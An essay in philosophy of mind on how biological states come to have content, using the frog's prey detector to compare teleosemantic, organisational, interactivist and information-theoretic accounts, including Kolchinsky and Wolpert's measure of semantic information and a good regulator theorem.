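The case goes back to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), for which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. (Maturana later worked with Varela.) They reported that a frog chooses its food only by size and movement. It will starve among motionless food, but a dangled scrap of meat or any other small moving object can fool it.

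They placed the frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and used magnets behind it to slide objects over the inner surface. One kind of fibre responded to small dark objects moving through its part of the visual field. It did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, but it responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, it again did not respond. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

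But "bug" is a loose description of what makes the fibre fire. The fibre doesn't respond to a dark square slightly wider than its patch if a straight edge enters first, but it responds well if a corner does. When a small object stops inside the patch, the fibre keeps firing. If the lights then go out for a tenth of a second, the fibre stops and stays silent after they come back on, although the object is still there. So philosophers are simplifying when they say, as they usually do, that the frog detects a "small, dark, moving thing". They also usually argue about a later signal, the one that makes the frog dart out its tongue.

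### How a signal can be wrong

The simplest theory of content, on which a state is about whatever causes it, cannot explain how a state could be wrong. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's signal, so on this theory the signal is about flies or pellets, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the same problem arises for every state, because anything that causes a state becomes part of what it is about. If crumpled paper blowing down the street makes someone think "cat", then "cat" means "cat or crumpled paper". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

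An account of content therefore has to exclude some of the causes. A biologist could exclude pellets by deciding that the frog is after flies, but then the standard of correctness would be hers, not the frog's.

### From selection to content

Teleosemantic theories take the standard from biological function. The usual version goes as follows.

1. A trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals to survive and so explains why animals have hearts now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so a trait can fail at its function.
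2. Some traits work by means of a signal that one part of an animal produces and another part responds to. The two parts can also be two animals.
3. The response does what selection favoured it for only if the world is a certain way. That condition is the signal's content.
4. The signal is true if the condition holds and false if it doesn't.

David Papineau, one of the founders of the approach, illustrates the third step in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkeys climb trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear a second, and look down when they hear a third. Climbing a tree helps a monkey survive if there is a leopard about, so the first call means "leopard". If a monkey gives that call when there is no leopard, the call is false and climbing does not help the others.

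Most defenders accept that other processes, such as learning by trial and error, can take the place of natural selection. Some also count only recent selection, which explains why an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight.

### Food, a fly or something small and dark

Fodor objected that functions are too indeterminate to yield a single content. Suppose that every small dark moving thing in the ancestral ponds was a fly. Snapping at small dark moving things would then have helped frogs exactly as much as snapping at flies. We can therefore describe the detector's function as detecting flies or as detecting small dark moving things, but snapping at the pellet is a mistake only under the first description.

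The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts have always thumped as they pumped, but they did not spread because they thumped. This rules out side effects, but as Karen Neander pointed out, it doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs fed themselves by detecting small dark things. Both the detecting and the feeding helped the detector to spread. She draws a comparison with a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope's blood takes up more oxygen, so the animal can move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and stays healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, so a theory of content needs a reason to pick out one of them.

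Ruth Millikan finds the reason in the part of the frog that uses the signal, the mechanism that darts out the tongue. On her account, when snapping helped ancestral frogs survive, the thing in front of them had to be nourishing, but it did not have to be dark or even a fly. The signal therefore means roughly "frog food here, now", and it is false when a pellet triggers it. The frogs needed oxygen too, but oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs, so Millikan's interpreters can leave it out of the signal's meaning.

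Critics object that a diseased fly or a nearby crow would also have spoiled the meal, so by the same reasoning the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or absent crows, so the visual system cannot have the function of signalling them. This reply is doubtful, because if most flies are healthy, a small dark moving thing is also a fairly good sign of healthy food.

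Neander starts from the visual system instead. Frogs' eyes have been sensitive to size, darkness and movement but never to nourishment, and selection cannot have favoured the system for a sensitivity it never had. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving". Since the eye also responds to the light that a fly reflects, she has to explain why the signal isn't about the light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

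On Neander's account, a frog's visual system represents small dark moving things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly and is merely unlucky. Frogs can still misperceive on this account. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which do not fit that description.

The everyday answer is that the frog's signal represents a fly, and Fred Dretske's theory might seem to support this. For Dretske, a state indicates a condition if, in normal circumstances, the state never occurs without the condition. Indication cannot be wrong, so to allow for misrepresentation he proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. If every small dark moving thing in the ancestral ponds was a fly, the frog's signal indicated flies and may have acquired the function of doing so.

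But Dretske himself saw the difficulty in a case about bacteria. Some marine bacteria are harmed by oxygen and contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards mud with little of it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error, and the frog's signal does not seem to be one either.

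Dretske proposed that only a creature that can learn has states with a definite content. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz, or by any number of other signs, there would be no fixed list of signs that its state could be about instead of flies. The ordinary frog's inborn response would then have no definite content. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so there is a complete list of the signs it used. Dretske later seems to have stopped requiring learning for content in general.

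The proposals judge the same signal differently:

| What the signal is about | Set off by a fly | Set off by an edible beetle | Set off by a lead pellet | Set off by an experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | true | true | false | false |
| A fly | true | false | false | false |
| Something small, dark and moving | true | true | true | false |

Millikan's answer looks stranger for the kimu, a creature invented by Paul Pietroski, than it does for the frog. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means "no snorf this way", even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them if one held a red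 flag. On Neander's theory, the state means "red". Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory and argues that we must distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. She points out that a tortoise could not otherwise think of something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

Neander and her allies reply that scientists who study vision explain how an animal gets from the visible surface of things to what lies behind it, so the animal has to represent the surface first. This seems right about what the eye contributes, though Millikan's account seems better about what the snap depends on. Both relations are facts about frogs and their ancestors. But if a biologist can call either of them the content, depending on whether she is explaining sight or feeding, then her interests help settle what the signal is about. Daniel Dennett accepts that content may be indeterminate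 in cases like the frog's, and Papineau took the same view of creatures without beliefs and desires. It would be a more serious problem if our own beliefs were equally indeterminate.

Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines the two approaches. He defines a system's task functions as outcomes that it produces robustly, in varied circumstances, and that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning, or by helping the organism itself to persist. An inner state has content if it correlates with something in the world, or shares a structure with it, and this relation explains how the system achieves such an outcome. For the frog, the outcome is catching food, and the signal's correlation with food at a certain place helps to explain the catch. This seems to favour Millikan's answer, but Shea's account also depends on Neander's correlation between the state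 and the world.

### Objective, but not in the present

Teleosemanticists want to show that inner states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact", as Peter Godfrey-Smith puts it in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*. They appeal to the history of selection because what fed a frog's ancestors doesn't depend on anyone's decision. Searle objected that biologists supply the standard when they call pumping the heart's function, because they value life. A teleosemanticist can answer that by "function" she only means the effect that explains why there are hearts. When she says a heart "should" pump, she means that hearts spread because they pumped, and she need not think it good that they did.

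But teleosemantics bases content on the frog's history of selection, not on its present dynamics. History would also determine which of two mirror-image patterns the builder had stored in the four-unit Hopfield network, which the network's dynamics could not show. Rocha similarly claims that selection has to shape the attractors. Under teleosemantics, two systems could therefore have the same states, attractors and basins and still differ in content because they had different pasts.

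García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, object that such theories turn an organism's ends into an observer's projection. That seems too strong. A minted coin and a perfect forgery might match atom for atom, but it would still be a fact that only one of them came from the mint. Their objection is stronger if they mean that ancestry leaves out how a living organism pursues its ends now. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who study the physics of information, similarly object that a system's past can affect what it does next only through its present state.

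### A frog with no past

Donald Davidson's (1987) Swampman illustrates the same point more vividly. By accident, particles in a swamp form an exact duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate walks and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so no process of selection has given his parts a function. According to teleosemantics, then, he has no beliefs, and nothing he seems to think is true or false.

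A Swampfrog shows the difficulty without the complications of human thought. It snaps at flies and lives on them, and if it meets only pellets, it starves. But according to the theory, its signal is neither true when it catches a fly nor false when it catches a pellet.

Dretske replied by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel. The duplicate matches the original except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't failing at anything, though we might want to call it broken. Dretske suggested that we should give up our first impression of Swampman, just as we should give up the impression that the gauge is broken.

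This is easier to accept for a car than for a creature that seems to see. Many philosophers think that conscious experience depends only on what is happening in the body at the time. If so, Swampman experiences red whenever Davidson would, and it seems to him that something red is in front of him. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this seeming already looks like a state with content. Dretske avoided the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious, but few people will find that easier to believe than the claim that Swampman's states have no content.

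Millikan and Neander argue instead that our impressions of Swampman are not evidence. People in 1700 would have called any liquid that looked and tasted like water "water", but they would have been wrong if it was not H₂O. Likewise, Swampman might look exactly like a thinker and not be one. On this view, we should choose the theory that best explains actual creatures and then accept what it implies about imaginary ones.

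The method is reasonable, but the comparison with water is not perfect. The hidden structure of water explains why it boils and freezes as it does. A frog's history explains how frogs came to have their detectors, but not why this frog snaps now, since a duplicate without that history would snap too. Real organisms also raise a small version of the problem. The first kimu with the mutation responds to red exactly as its great-grandchildren do, but only the descendants have a response that selection has favoured. The response therefore acquires its content some generations after the behaviour that the content is meant to explain.

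Shea's account softens this result. Swampfrog has no task functions when it first appears, so its first snap is still neither right nor wrong, but it begins to acquire task functions once feeding has helped it to persist or it has learned something.

Swampfrog is less of a problem for the claim that food is significant for it, because the frog's body runs down without food whatever its ancestry. If teleosemantics is only an account of content, it can allow that a fly matters to Swampfrog and deny only that Swampfrog represents the fly.

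### Functions without ancestors

Other philosophers try to ground functions in how an organism works now. García-Valdecasas and Deacon distinguish two ways a process can have an end. Sugar stirred into tea spreads until its concentration is the same everywhere, and then stops changing. They call this a terminal state. A target state is a condition that an organism has to keep doing work to maintain, because it would otherwise collapse. By this test, being an attractor is not enough to make a state a goal, since the evenly sweetened tea is also an attractor.

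Deacon's model of a target state is a simple molecular system called an autogen. It combines two processes that each supply conditions the other needs. In the first, molecules help to make one another, and in the second, some products of the first assemble into a shell that keeps the molecules together.

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, give conditions for a function that do not mention ancestors. A trait has a function if

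- it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system it belongs to,
- that organisation in turn produces and maintains the trait, and
- the system is differentiated, meaning that it produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart has a function because it circulates the blood that keeps the body going, and the body in turn maintains the heart. A candle flame also maintains itself, but it doesn't make distinct parts that play different roles, so nothing in it has a function.

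The frog's prey detector meets all the conditions, because it helps the frog feed and the food sustains the detector's nerve cells. Swampfrog's detector meets them too, from its first meal if not before. To explain content, we could keep Millikan's reasoning but apply it to the living frog instead of its ancestors. The signal would then be about whatever must be present for a snap to help maintain the frog. That is food, so a signal triggered by the pellet would be a mistake.

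This account has more difficulty explaining a trait that has stopped working. If a frog's detector fails completely, it no longer helps to maintain the frog, so by the first condition it would have no function and could not be malfunctioning. Defenders can say that it belongs to a type of trait that normally helps to maintain the organism, but then they have to explain what makes this broken detector a member of that type. An obvious answer is that it descends from detectors that worked, but that makes function depend on history again.

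Mark Bickhard, who has developed a theory of representation since the 1980s, also rejects history as the source of content, but he thinks the more important problem with teleosemantics is that the frog cannot apply the theory's standard. An evolutionary biologist may compare what is in front of the frog with what fed its ancestors, but the frog has no way to make that comparison. Bickhard argues that if the frog can never find out that it was wrong, its errors cannot guide what it does or help it to learn. He therefore requires that a system be able, at least sometimes, to detect its own errors.

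His account begins with systems that can change what they do to keep themselves going, as a bacterium can but a candle flame can't. Such a system has to select what to do next, and its state can indicate that a certain action will have a certain result. The frog's state indicates, roughly, that flicking its tongue in this direction will lead to eating. This presupposes that something suitable is there, and that presupposition is the content. If the tongue brings back a pellet and the expected result doesn't follow, the indication was false, and the frog can register that.

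What the frog does after the snap is therefore important, though it isn't on Millikan's account. If the frog spits out the pellet and is slower to snap at the next one, it has detected an error and used it. If it swallows the pellet and carries on exactly as before, there is no sign yet that it can tell the difference. Somebody could settle the question by watching frogs, without knowing anything about their evolution, and the same test would work on Swampfrog.

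One objection is that the frog needs a second signal to register that it hasn't eaten, and that signal might also be wrong. Bickhard can reply that the second signal doesn't have to represent anything. The frog's throat and stomach either go into the expected state or they don't, and its next action depends on which. This stops the regress of signals, but it leaves out some errors. Suppose a fly carries a parasite that kills the frog a month later. The frog will never connect the two events, so by Bickhard's standard its state was probably not wrong. Whether that is a fault depends on whether an animal's states can have content that the animal has no way to check. Human beliefs seem to have such content, since people believed things about the far side of the Moon long before anyone could look.

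### The "hard problem of content"

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much of the evolutionary story but deny that it leads to content. They grant that certain features of the world reliably cause the frog's signal, that the signal tends to cause a snap, and that selection favoured the signal for both reasons. They think this makes the frog's response directed at something, but doesn't give the signal the function of representing that "things stand thus and so". The hard problem of content, as they call it, is to explain how a natural state could have that function.

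Mann and Pain (2021) separate two arguments in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. The first concerns truth. When scientists say that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, they mean only that the two vary together. The rings can't be false, even if a botanist miscounts them. A state that has the *function* of varying with something may fail to do so, but failure alone doesn't make it false, just as a heart that doesn't pump isn't false about anything.

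The second argument starts from the premise that content presents its object in a particular way. Someone may believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is, though both are Venus. But if snapping at flies helped frogs, it helped them under every true description of those flies, so natural selection cannot make the frog's signal present flies in one way rather than another. Hutto and Myin conclude that content appears only with social practices such as making claims in a shared language. In their view, simpler minds have directedness without content, which they call "Ur-intentionality".

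Mann and Pain answer the argument about truth on Millikan's behalf. They agree that adding a function to a correlation does not produce content, but deny that Millikan claims it does. Smoke correlates with fire whether or not anyone uses it. The frog's signal is different because its producer and its user evolved together, and the user's needs determine which state of the world the signal has to match. The signal can occur without that match. They describe the frog's case in terms of flies, so the signal is true if the moving dot that sets it off is a fly. If the dot is only a shadow, the signal is false, which explains why the frog catches nothing.

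The account also allows a signal to be true by luck. If a nerve misfires just as a fly is in the right place, the frog's tongue catches the fly. The signal was true even though the visual system malfunctioned. The account therefore distinguishes a signal's truth from the proper working of whatever produced it, which the comparison with the heart does not do.

John Haugeland argued that biology cannot make a whole species wrong. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A pattern of red and green stripes also sets off their detector, though butterflies with those stripes are usually safe. Every normal bird reacts to the stripes, so according to Haugeland there is no basis for saying that they all mistake the stripes for yellow. He may be right about yellow, but Millikan could say that the detector's state means "poisonous", because that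 is what had to be true for avoidance to help the birds. All of them would then be wrong about an edible striped butterfly. On her theory, a species can share an error provided that enough of its ancestors were right often enough.

Mann and Pain answer the argument from the morning star by denying that a state must present its object in one particular way to be true or false. They add that Millikan has another explanation of cases like Venus. Their answer seems right for the frog, since the phrase "frog food" is ours and nothing suggests that the frog distinguishes between that description and others of the same thing. But it also means that the content is much thinner than that of a human belief. Mann and Pain worry that without the second argument the dispute may be only about words. Both sides agree on what the eye and tongue do and why frogs evolved this way, but only one side calls the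 match between signal and world "truth".

Enactivists object to Hutto and Myin from the opposite direction. Froese (2014), reviewing their book *Radicalizing Enactivism*, welcomes their rejection of content. But he complains that they describe basic minds as an organism's "interest-driven" dealings with the world without explaining what makes something an organism or gives it an interest. He thinks they need enactivism's theory of organisms as precarious and self-producing, from which they keep their distance.

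On that theory, the frog and Swampfrog both have an interest in food, and enactive sense-making starts from that interest. The reply fills a gap, since past selection alone does not explain why anything matters to an animal now. But although it explains why the pellet is useless to the frog, it doesn't explain why the frog snapped at it. The frog snapped because its visual system responds to small dark moving things, and the system responds this way because such things were usually food in the ponds where frogs evolved.

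## A food-caching bird and the measurement of meaningful information

Some birds hide seeds in autumn and find them in winter by remembering where they put them. The memory helps only if it matches the forest the bird is in. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a measure of meaningful information based on this kind of match. They set aside teleosemantics, which depends on past selection, because they want a measure that applies to any physical system, whatever its history.

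Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another. Shannon deliberately left out what a message means. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these correlations syntactic information, and they call the part that a system needs to continue existing semantic information.

### Birds in the wrong forest

Imagine many forests, each with a bird that has hidden its food there. Someone moves the birds at random from forest to forest. The birds' memories and the caches are unchanged, but they no longer match. A year later, more birds will have died than if nobody had moved them, and the difference measures how much the information was worth to them.

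Moving rocks from field to field makes almost no difference to how many crumble into dust within a year. A hurricane is more like a bird, because it lasts only while a warm sea supplies it with energy. But if someone moved hurricanes around the Caribbean in summer, always to places with warm water and cool air above it, about as many would survive the next hour as if they had been left in place. A hurricane needs a warm sea, but its state doesn't have to match the details of one particular stretch of water the way the bird's memory has to match one particular forest.

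### Counting the meaningful bits

Let X be the bird's state, including its memory, and Y the state of the forest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method has five steps.

1. Measure the correlation between bird and forest by their mutual information, I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))]. This is zero if the two are independent. If a cache is equally likely to be under any of eight trees and the bird always remembers which, it is 3 bits.
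2. Choose a later time τ and measure the bird's viability then as negative entropy, V = Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x), where p(x) is now the probability of state x at time τ. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more states. A living bird occupies a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in, whereas a decaying one can end up in any of a vast number.
3. Scramble all the information by replacing p(x,y) with p(x) × p(y) at the start, and let the same dynamics run. The value of the information is the viability lost, V(actual) − V(scrambled).
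4. Scramble only part of it. A coarse-graining function φ sorts the states of the forest into groups, and the bird's state may then depend only on the group: p̂(x|y) = p(x|φ(y)). Of all the functions that leave the viability unchanged, find the one that keeps the fewest bits. That number of bits is the amount of semantic information.
5. Find the semantic content of a state x, which is the distribution p̂(y|x) after the scrambling in step 4. It gives the probability of each state of the forest when the bird is in state x.

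Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the fourth step with a system that has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings. One bit specifies which of two places has food, and the other 1,000, which record, say, the pattern of fallen leaves, make no difference to its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits lowers the system's viability but doesn't show which bits were responsible. If we instead group all the surroundings with food in the same place, the system keeps only the bit about food and survives just as well, so only that bit is meaningful. When the system's state indicates the first place, its semantic content is that the food is certainly there, while every pattern of leaves is as probable as before.

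They also simulated an agent on a row of five places, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle with a correct record of where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. It can eat food one place away, so it doesn't need to know which of the three middle places the food is in. Treating those three as one leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so only about 1.37 bits are meaningful. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability after five steps by 22.1 bits.

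Sometimes more than one coarse-graining keeps the fewest bits. Suppose a bird remembers two caches, either of which would last it the winter, and can reach only one of them in time. Scrambling its memory of either cache does no harm as long as the other memory survives. Each memory is therefore meaningful under only one of the two coarse-grainings, and the method provides no basis for choosing between them.

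So far the information has been in the system from the start, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this stored semantic information. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient instead gains information as it goes. They measure such observed information by transfer entropy, which at each step is

I(X(t+1); Y(t) | X(t)).

The information a system acquires from its surroundings is how much their present state reveals about the system's next state beyond what its own present state reveals. Scrambling the system's response to its surroundings, while leaving the starting conditions unchanged, tests what this information is worth. If a system normally finds out in its first step which of two places has food, scrambling this response makes it go to the wrong place half the time.

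### Harmful information and false information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert think that, on their account, a system misrepresents the world when information has negative value. In a variant of their simulation, the agent moves away from the place where its record puts the food. The information lowers the agent's viability by 13.7 bits, because an agent with a scrambled record sometimes runs into the food by accident. But the agent's record is correct in every run, and the harm comes from its behaviour, so negative value doesn't show that anything in the agent is false.

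A bird makes a more ordinary mistake if it remembers hiding its seeds under an oak after a squirrel has moved them to a beech. Suppose this happens to one bird in ten. The memory's content is then that the seeds are under the oak with a probability of 0.9 and under the beech with a probability of 0.1. The unlucky bird's memory isn't false, because its content allows for the beech. The theory that a state is about whatever causes it had the same problem with the frog's signal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a measure for single pairs of states, log₂[p̂(x,y) / (p̂(x) × p̂(y))], which is negative if a state makes the actual surroundings look less likely than they would without it. By this measure, the unlucky bird's memory would count as misleading, which is closer to what we mean by a mistake.

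### When death gets the best score

Negative entropy is an odd measure of survival because it depends on how widely probability is spread across states, not on which states they are. Suppose a living bird is equally likely to be in any of 16 states, and a dead bird is always in the same state. The living bird then has a viability of −4 bits, and the dead bird has a viability of 0, the highest possible score.

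Kolchinsky and Wolpert deal with this by also counting the entropy within each state. "Dead" covers an enormous number of arrangements of matter. If S(x) is the entropy within state x, viability becomes

V = Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x) − Σ p(x) × S(x).

(Their appendix gives the formula without the minus signs that their definition of viability requires.) In the simulation, they set S(x) to zero for living states and 100 bits for death, and the value of 22.1 bits results largely from this choice. The food is at one end of the row in two cases out of five, and a random record then fails to lead the agent to it three times out of five. So about 24 per cent of the scrambled agents starve, which at 100 bits per death is a loss of roughly 24 bits. With 200 bits per death, the information would have been worth about twice as much, with no more agents dying.

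Even the corrected measure can miss a death, because a bird that freezes in January may stay about as well ordered as a living one until the thaw. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, but they argue that it is necessary for survival. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to one, so a bacterium whose state is spread widely over the possibilities is almost certainly not alive. The probability that the system is in one of its living states would be a more direct measure, but it would require specifying those states.

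### What the scientist chooses

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their definition is grounded in the intrinsic dynamics of a system and its environment, but also that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They defend this by pointing out that a viability function has to apply to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, whereas an economist's utility function is specific to one situation. They also point out that an agent usually has to keep existing to achieve anything else.

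Later papers make a stronger claim. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) calls viability "endogenously defined". *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, 2025) describes it as an emergent property of the dynamics, not imposed from outside. This is partly right, because once a scientist has chosen a viability function, the dynamics determine how many birds starve. But she can't tell from the dynamics alone whether to use negative entropy, expected lifetime or something else. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests other functions, such as an organism's change in carbon or phosphorus.

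The result also depends on three further choices:

- The boundary. If the system is the bird together with its caches, its memories match something inside the system, and moving the whole system to another forest leaves the match intact. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), which develops a related measure, treats the boundary as part of the observer's description and leaves it to future work to check whether results hold across several plausible boundaries.
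- The timescale. A minute after the move, the birds are no worse off. After a century, all of them are dead whether anyone moved them or not. The information has value only at times in between.
- The initial distribution. If every bird hid its food under the same tree in identical forests, the mutual information would be zero, because neither the memories nor the caches would vary. Moving the birds would do no harm, though each would still starve if it forgot the tree. The hurricanes also did well only because every place in the distribution had a warm sea.

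Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices objectively by looking for the boundary, timescale and distribution that maximise the value or amount of semantic information. They also propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, so the search could find agents automatically. This is a reasonable method because, although researchers choose what to maximise, the result depends on the system they are studying.

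However, they leave open which of their measures to maximise, and different measures may identify different systems. The distribution that makes memory most valuable may also describe forests in which no bird has ever lived. Someone must also choose a viability function before the search can start.

They suggest that it may be possible to derive the viability function itself from the attractor landscape of the system and its environment. Bartlett and colleagues similarly say that viability could mean avoiding a "death-like attractor". In the simulation with five places, a dead agent has only about a 10⁻³⁴ chance of returning to life, so studying the dynamics would reveal a region that agents enter and practically never leave. But that doesn't show that the region is death, since we don't usually say that a tadpole has died when it becomes a frog, even though it never turns back.

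The landscape therefore shows which changes are permanent, but we need another criterion to tell which of them end the system. Beer and colleagues derived one for the glider from its network of processes. A similar derivation for a bird would make its viability system-relative, but the standard would come from the bird's organisation and not from its attractors alone.

### Foragers, a bacterium and a planet of daisies

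Sowinski and colleagues applied the framework to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and dies when it runs out. The forager detects food within a distance R, heads towards it and can collect it from a distance r. They used its expected lifetime as the viability function. They then added noise to its sense of direction and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. At noise level η, the heading may be wrong by up to 180 × η degrees either way, and the forager receives log₂(1/η) bits each time it detects food.

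Small errors made almost no difference to the forager's lifetime, because it still passed close enough to the food to collect it. Above a critical level of noise, it began to miss food and its lifetime fell sharply. This level is

η = (1/π) × arcsin(r/R).

If the forager can detect food twice as far away as it can collect it, the critical level is 1/6, which means errors of up to 30 degrees. It then needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, per detection. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolic rate. It also stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues gave the forager other ways of searching or used the median lifetime, so here, at least, the choice of survival measure hardly matters.

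But the result depends on ignoring small losses. Any error in direction makes the forager's path slightly longer, so it never lives quite as long as a forager with a perfect sensor. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original definition allows no loss of viability. Taken strictly, it would make every bit from a perfect sensor meaningful, and an exact direction contains infinitely many bits.

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, make the tolerance explicit. They simulated a bacterium that swims by running and tumbling on a grid of 100 squares. It starves after 20 steps without food, and it can count up to nine nutrients around it. They limited how high it could count and measured how many bacteria were alive at step 200, using 20,000 runs. When the source released one nutrient per step, a bacterium that could count to three achieved at least 90 per cent of the best survival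 rate. With two or three nutrients per step, it had to count to four to do the same, because a lower limit made it harder to tell a good place from a better one. Counting higher gave the bacterium more syntactic information but improved its survival little, though a researcher who accepted less than a 10 per cent loss might have set the limits higher.

Larger systems are harder to test. Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, modelled a planet where dark daisies absorb light and warm the surface, while white ones reflect it and cool the surface. The model has four variables: the areas of the two kinds of daisy, the planet's temperature and its star's brightness. There are 14 ways to divide these between an agent and its environment. They chose the daisies as the agent because this seemed "most natural", and defined viability as the expected share of the habitable area that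 daisies cover. They left out the scrambling because it would have taken too much computation, so their results show how closely the daisies and the planet are correlated, but not which correlations the daisies need.

The formulas also work when the goal plainly belongs to people. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses them to study an engineered drug-delivery system. So a high score doesn't by itself show that information matters to a system for its own sake, because that depends on where the viability function came from.

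### Must a good regulator have a model?

A bird that keeps finding its caches seems to have some kind of model of its forest. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Their proof covered only regulators without unnecessary complexity. Researchers have since built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that covers all good regulators, using a different notion of a model.

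In their setting, time passes in discrete steps and nothing happens by chance. An agent's state x determines its action. The action and the environment's state y determine the environment's next state and what the agent senses, and this sensory input, together with x, determines the agent's next state. An observer specifies a good set G, which contains the pairs (x,y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of pairs that meets three conditions:

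- R contains at least one pair.
- If the agent and environment are in R now, they will be in R at the next step.
- Every pair in R is also in G.

If the agent and environment start in R, they therefore stay within G for ever. The definition doesn't require success from every starting point.

The observer can now interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

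ψ(x) = {y : (x,y) is in R}.

According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator with sets G and R exactly when these beliefs meet three conditions. First, at least one state of the agent has a belief that some state of the environment could satisfy. Second, after each action and sensory input, the new belief allows for everything that could follow from the old one. Third, whenever a belief is true, the agent's goal is met. The proof is short because each of these conditions restates one of the conditions on R. The theorem is largely a translation between two descriptions of the same behaviour, and it doesn't predict that the bird's brain contains a map of the forest.

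Suppose a bird's cache is under either an oak or a beech. The bird remembers one of the two trees as the location and always flies to that tree. Neither the memory nor the cache's location changes. If G contains the pairs of memory and cache location in which the bird finds its food, R can be the two pairs in which they match. A bird that remembers the oak then believes that the cache is under the oak. If someone moves the bird to a forest where the cache is under a beech, the belief is false.

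Suppose that both forests have so much wild food that the bird survives wherever its cache is, and that G contains every pair in which it survives. R can then be all four pairs, in which case a bird that remembers the oak has no belief about which tree the cache is under. But R can also be just the two matching pairs, and then the bird still believes that the cache is under the oak. Both interpretations satisfy the theorem, and the bird and the forest are the same under each.

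Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence, saying that models are "imposed" on a system from outside and that a different observer might attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system. An observer has to choose the agent's boundary, its goals and how it pursues them. But she can't choose just any interpretation, because the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real. In the terms used here, the model is observer-relative, but which models fit is a system-relative fact.

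Some of the models that fit are trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without ever changing its state, so the theorem lets an observer say that it believes the door is where it should be. That belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues see no need to take it seriously. A detective's state, however, changes with what she learns as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues think this explains the simple robots, which also have models in this sense, though the models may be trivial.

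They also suggest reducing the observer's role by letting the good set contain every state in which the system still exists. The observer could then always take the largest possible R, so she would no longer choose the beliefs either. She would still have to decide where the system ends and what counts as its continued existence, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scientist does.

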